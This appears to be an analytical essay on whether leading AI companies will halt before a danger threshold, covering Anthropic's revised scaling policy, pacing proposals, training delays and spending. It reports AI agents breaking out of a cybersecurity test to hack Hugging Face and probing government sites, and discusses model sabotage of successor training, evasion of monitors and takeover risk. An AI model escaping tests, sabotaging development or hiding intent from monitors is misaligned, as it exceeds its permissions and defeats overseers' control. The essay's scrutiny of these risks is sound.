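Since 2023 the leading AI companies have called for slowdowns, held back releases and delayed training runs, but none has said that it will stop below the danger threshold. Of these steps, only stopping would contradict the "racing forward" assumption.

### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped Anthropic's ability to follow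 its own safety procedures. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version.

Anthropic could have kept its promise and still trained a model able to defeat humanity, provided it met the safeguard requirements first. Keeping the promise would therefore have ruled out naive safety effort more clearly than it ruled out racing forward. Anthropic also left the requirements for its highest levels largely undefined, so the promise was vaguest for the models that matter most to Cotra's argument. It met the requirements for the first demanding level without pausing. In May 2025 it activated those safeguards, which were aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, and found the burden manageable.

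On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told TIME that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor repeated in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In Cotra's scenario, Magma has almost the same reason for not shutting Alex down.

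Anthropic had other reasons that would apply even without rivals. It had hoped that a model crossing a preset level would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Cotra had said in 2022 that evidence of danger might stay ambiguous in this way. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards without government help.

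The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer thinks its lead is significant. If every competitor at or near that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, the situation in which Cotra most expected companies to keep going.

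Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no company's safety commitments were worth anything. Whether Anthropic broke a promise is debatable, because it had always said it would revise the policy. But it withdrew its promise to pause before the promise ever required a pause, partly because it expected that keeping it would come to hurt the company. The withdrawal removes the clearest public reason to expect Anthropic to stop before the danger threshold, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic will pass it.

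### Is safety work still "naive"?

Cotra discussed the companies' plans in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expected to give AI systems a growing share of the safety work as the systems improved. She was fairly optimistic about this, provided there was a period of at least six months or so when AI could greatly speed up safety research but could not yet escape human control.

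Cotra's main worry was that companies would waste that period. None had said what fraction of its AI labor it would move to safety, and by then they would be under tremendous pressure from competitors. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 of them to safety. She thought this was more likely to cause failure than alignment turning out to be extremely hard.

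Cotra also treated slowing down as a matter of degree, ranging from the default path, where nearly all AI labor goes into building better AI, to a full pause, where none does. If AI were about to compress the whole transition into a year, she would want to stretch it to ten years or more by moving forward gradually, rather than stopping for a decade and then jumping ahead. A company that moved half its AI labor to safety and still passed the danger threshold would be racing forward by her 2022 definition, although its safety effort would be far from naive.

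Companies now go beyond basic and obvious steps against takeover. In its February policy, updated three times by the end of May, Anthropic treats sabotage by its own models as a distinct danger. For instance, a model widely used inside an AI company might manipulate how the company trains the next model. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by staff or models. It also plans to examine models' internal workings when it assesses their alignment, a measure Cotra suggested as an alternative to naive effort.

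In August 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring classifiers that check a model's internal activity for every token, or piece of text, that the model produces. They are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that they add about 20% to the computing power used to run the models they monitor, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

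Neither figure is enough to answer Cotra's question, because OpenAI's 20% is an overhead on the work it monitors, and Anthropic's transfer is of people, with no total to compare it to. Monitoring is better at catching a model that misbehaves now than at revealing one that will behave well until it can take over. For today's models, safety effort is clearly above the naive level, but for AI that can automate research, Anthropic wrote that it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

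### Calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The following month, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

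They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. People who run these companies know the pressure firsthand, so their account deserves weight. But it also gives them an excuse to continue, and signing did not commit them to changing their own conduct.

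OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a passage that Sloan (2026) quoted in *Pacing consensus*. He believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He had changed his mind partly because AI was now speeding up the development of its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet. In his view, slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the danger from the weaker models of the time, but spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly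 reduce the risk.

Within nine hours, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed Amodei's call for pacing, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The pacing they endorsed was compatible with racing forward. Amodei had written that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would continue development but take longer over each step, with outside evaluators checking their work.

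On 30 November, Amodei made the plan more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

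In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such a wait using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their forecast, the wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. That is about a third of the shortest delay Amodei had hoped for. The estimate depends on one model of AI progress, but the explanation is plausible whenever successive AI models are close in ability.

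Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believed that companies could build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is the nearest he came to a promise to stop, but Anthropic would judge when it applied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

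The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the limits would change over time and that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. If no company could show adequate safeguards, such an agreement might keep them all below the danger threshold. But no company had yet agreed to a particular limit, and the plan assumes that companies will pass each limit once they are ready.

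### Training that companies delayed

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which many in the industry took as a warning sign. OpenAI paused some training afterward. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some work on it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches this level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

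On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both developments as reasons for tighter safeguards. For two weeks, OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

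In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. By 23 October the company was writing about resuming frontier training with stronger defenses, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

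Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no incident forced it. The company put off pretraining its next model (the stage before reinforcement learning) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to have more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap. He was prepared to postpone the training further if necessary.

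Anthropic has also paused model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if every company adopted it. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

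These delays are only weak evidence against Cotra's assumption. OpenAI stopped some training to repair its safeguards and then prepared to continue, and Anthropic set a new start date when it announced its delay. Neither company tied its delay to a capability level it would not exceed.

### Releases and spending in the same months

The delays held back new models only briefly. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version of Astra, was among the strongest publicly available models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, when it had planned to begin pretraining their successor. The releases alone are weak evidence of racing forward, because a company could keep releasing models while staying below the danger threshold.

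Investment shows more about what companies expect to do. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By October, their plans for 2026 came to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Much of this pays for data centers that also serve existing customers, so the spending doesn't commit anyone to training a dangerous model, but it does make a long halt more expensive. Axios attributed roughly 40% of the US stock market's value to expectations about AI, which gives many investors a reason to oppose a halt.

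The two leading companies responded differently to these financial pressures. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went public in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the training delay, and now has shareholders who may be less patient with another delay.

### Incumbents and China

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competition. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford audits that might ruin a small one, and a limit on the most advanced AI could preserve the leading companies' advantage.

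Anthropic has since met part of the challenge by delaying its own training, at some disadvantage to itself. In its February policy, it also recommended sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. But if pacing does serve the leading companies, their self-interest would not make a slowdown less likely, because it gives them more reason to keep to an agreement on pacing. Such an agreement might only settle how quickly they approach the danger threshold together.

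China is a harder problem. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having a similar change of heart, and Sacks and others argued that an American slowdown would let less scrupulous rivals catch up. Amodei largely accepts this argument. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the export controls that help preserve the lead while the United States seeks a safety agreement with China.

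Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same American lead. Writing for the AI Futures Project, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume research only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

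Amodei treats China's behavior mainly as a limit on how far others can slow down, while Lifland thinks a pause could help change it. For that to work, Chinese leaders would have to believe the pause was sincere. The Chinese news outlet 财联社 introduced OpenAI's August announcement as the latest fashionable way for American AI companies to show off how powerful their models are. One news report is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think, but it shows that people can easily mistake restraint for advertising.

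Under Amodei's rule, the length of any slowdown depends on the American lead. If that lead ran out when American companies were just below the danger threshold, the rule would give them a reason to cross it.
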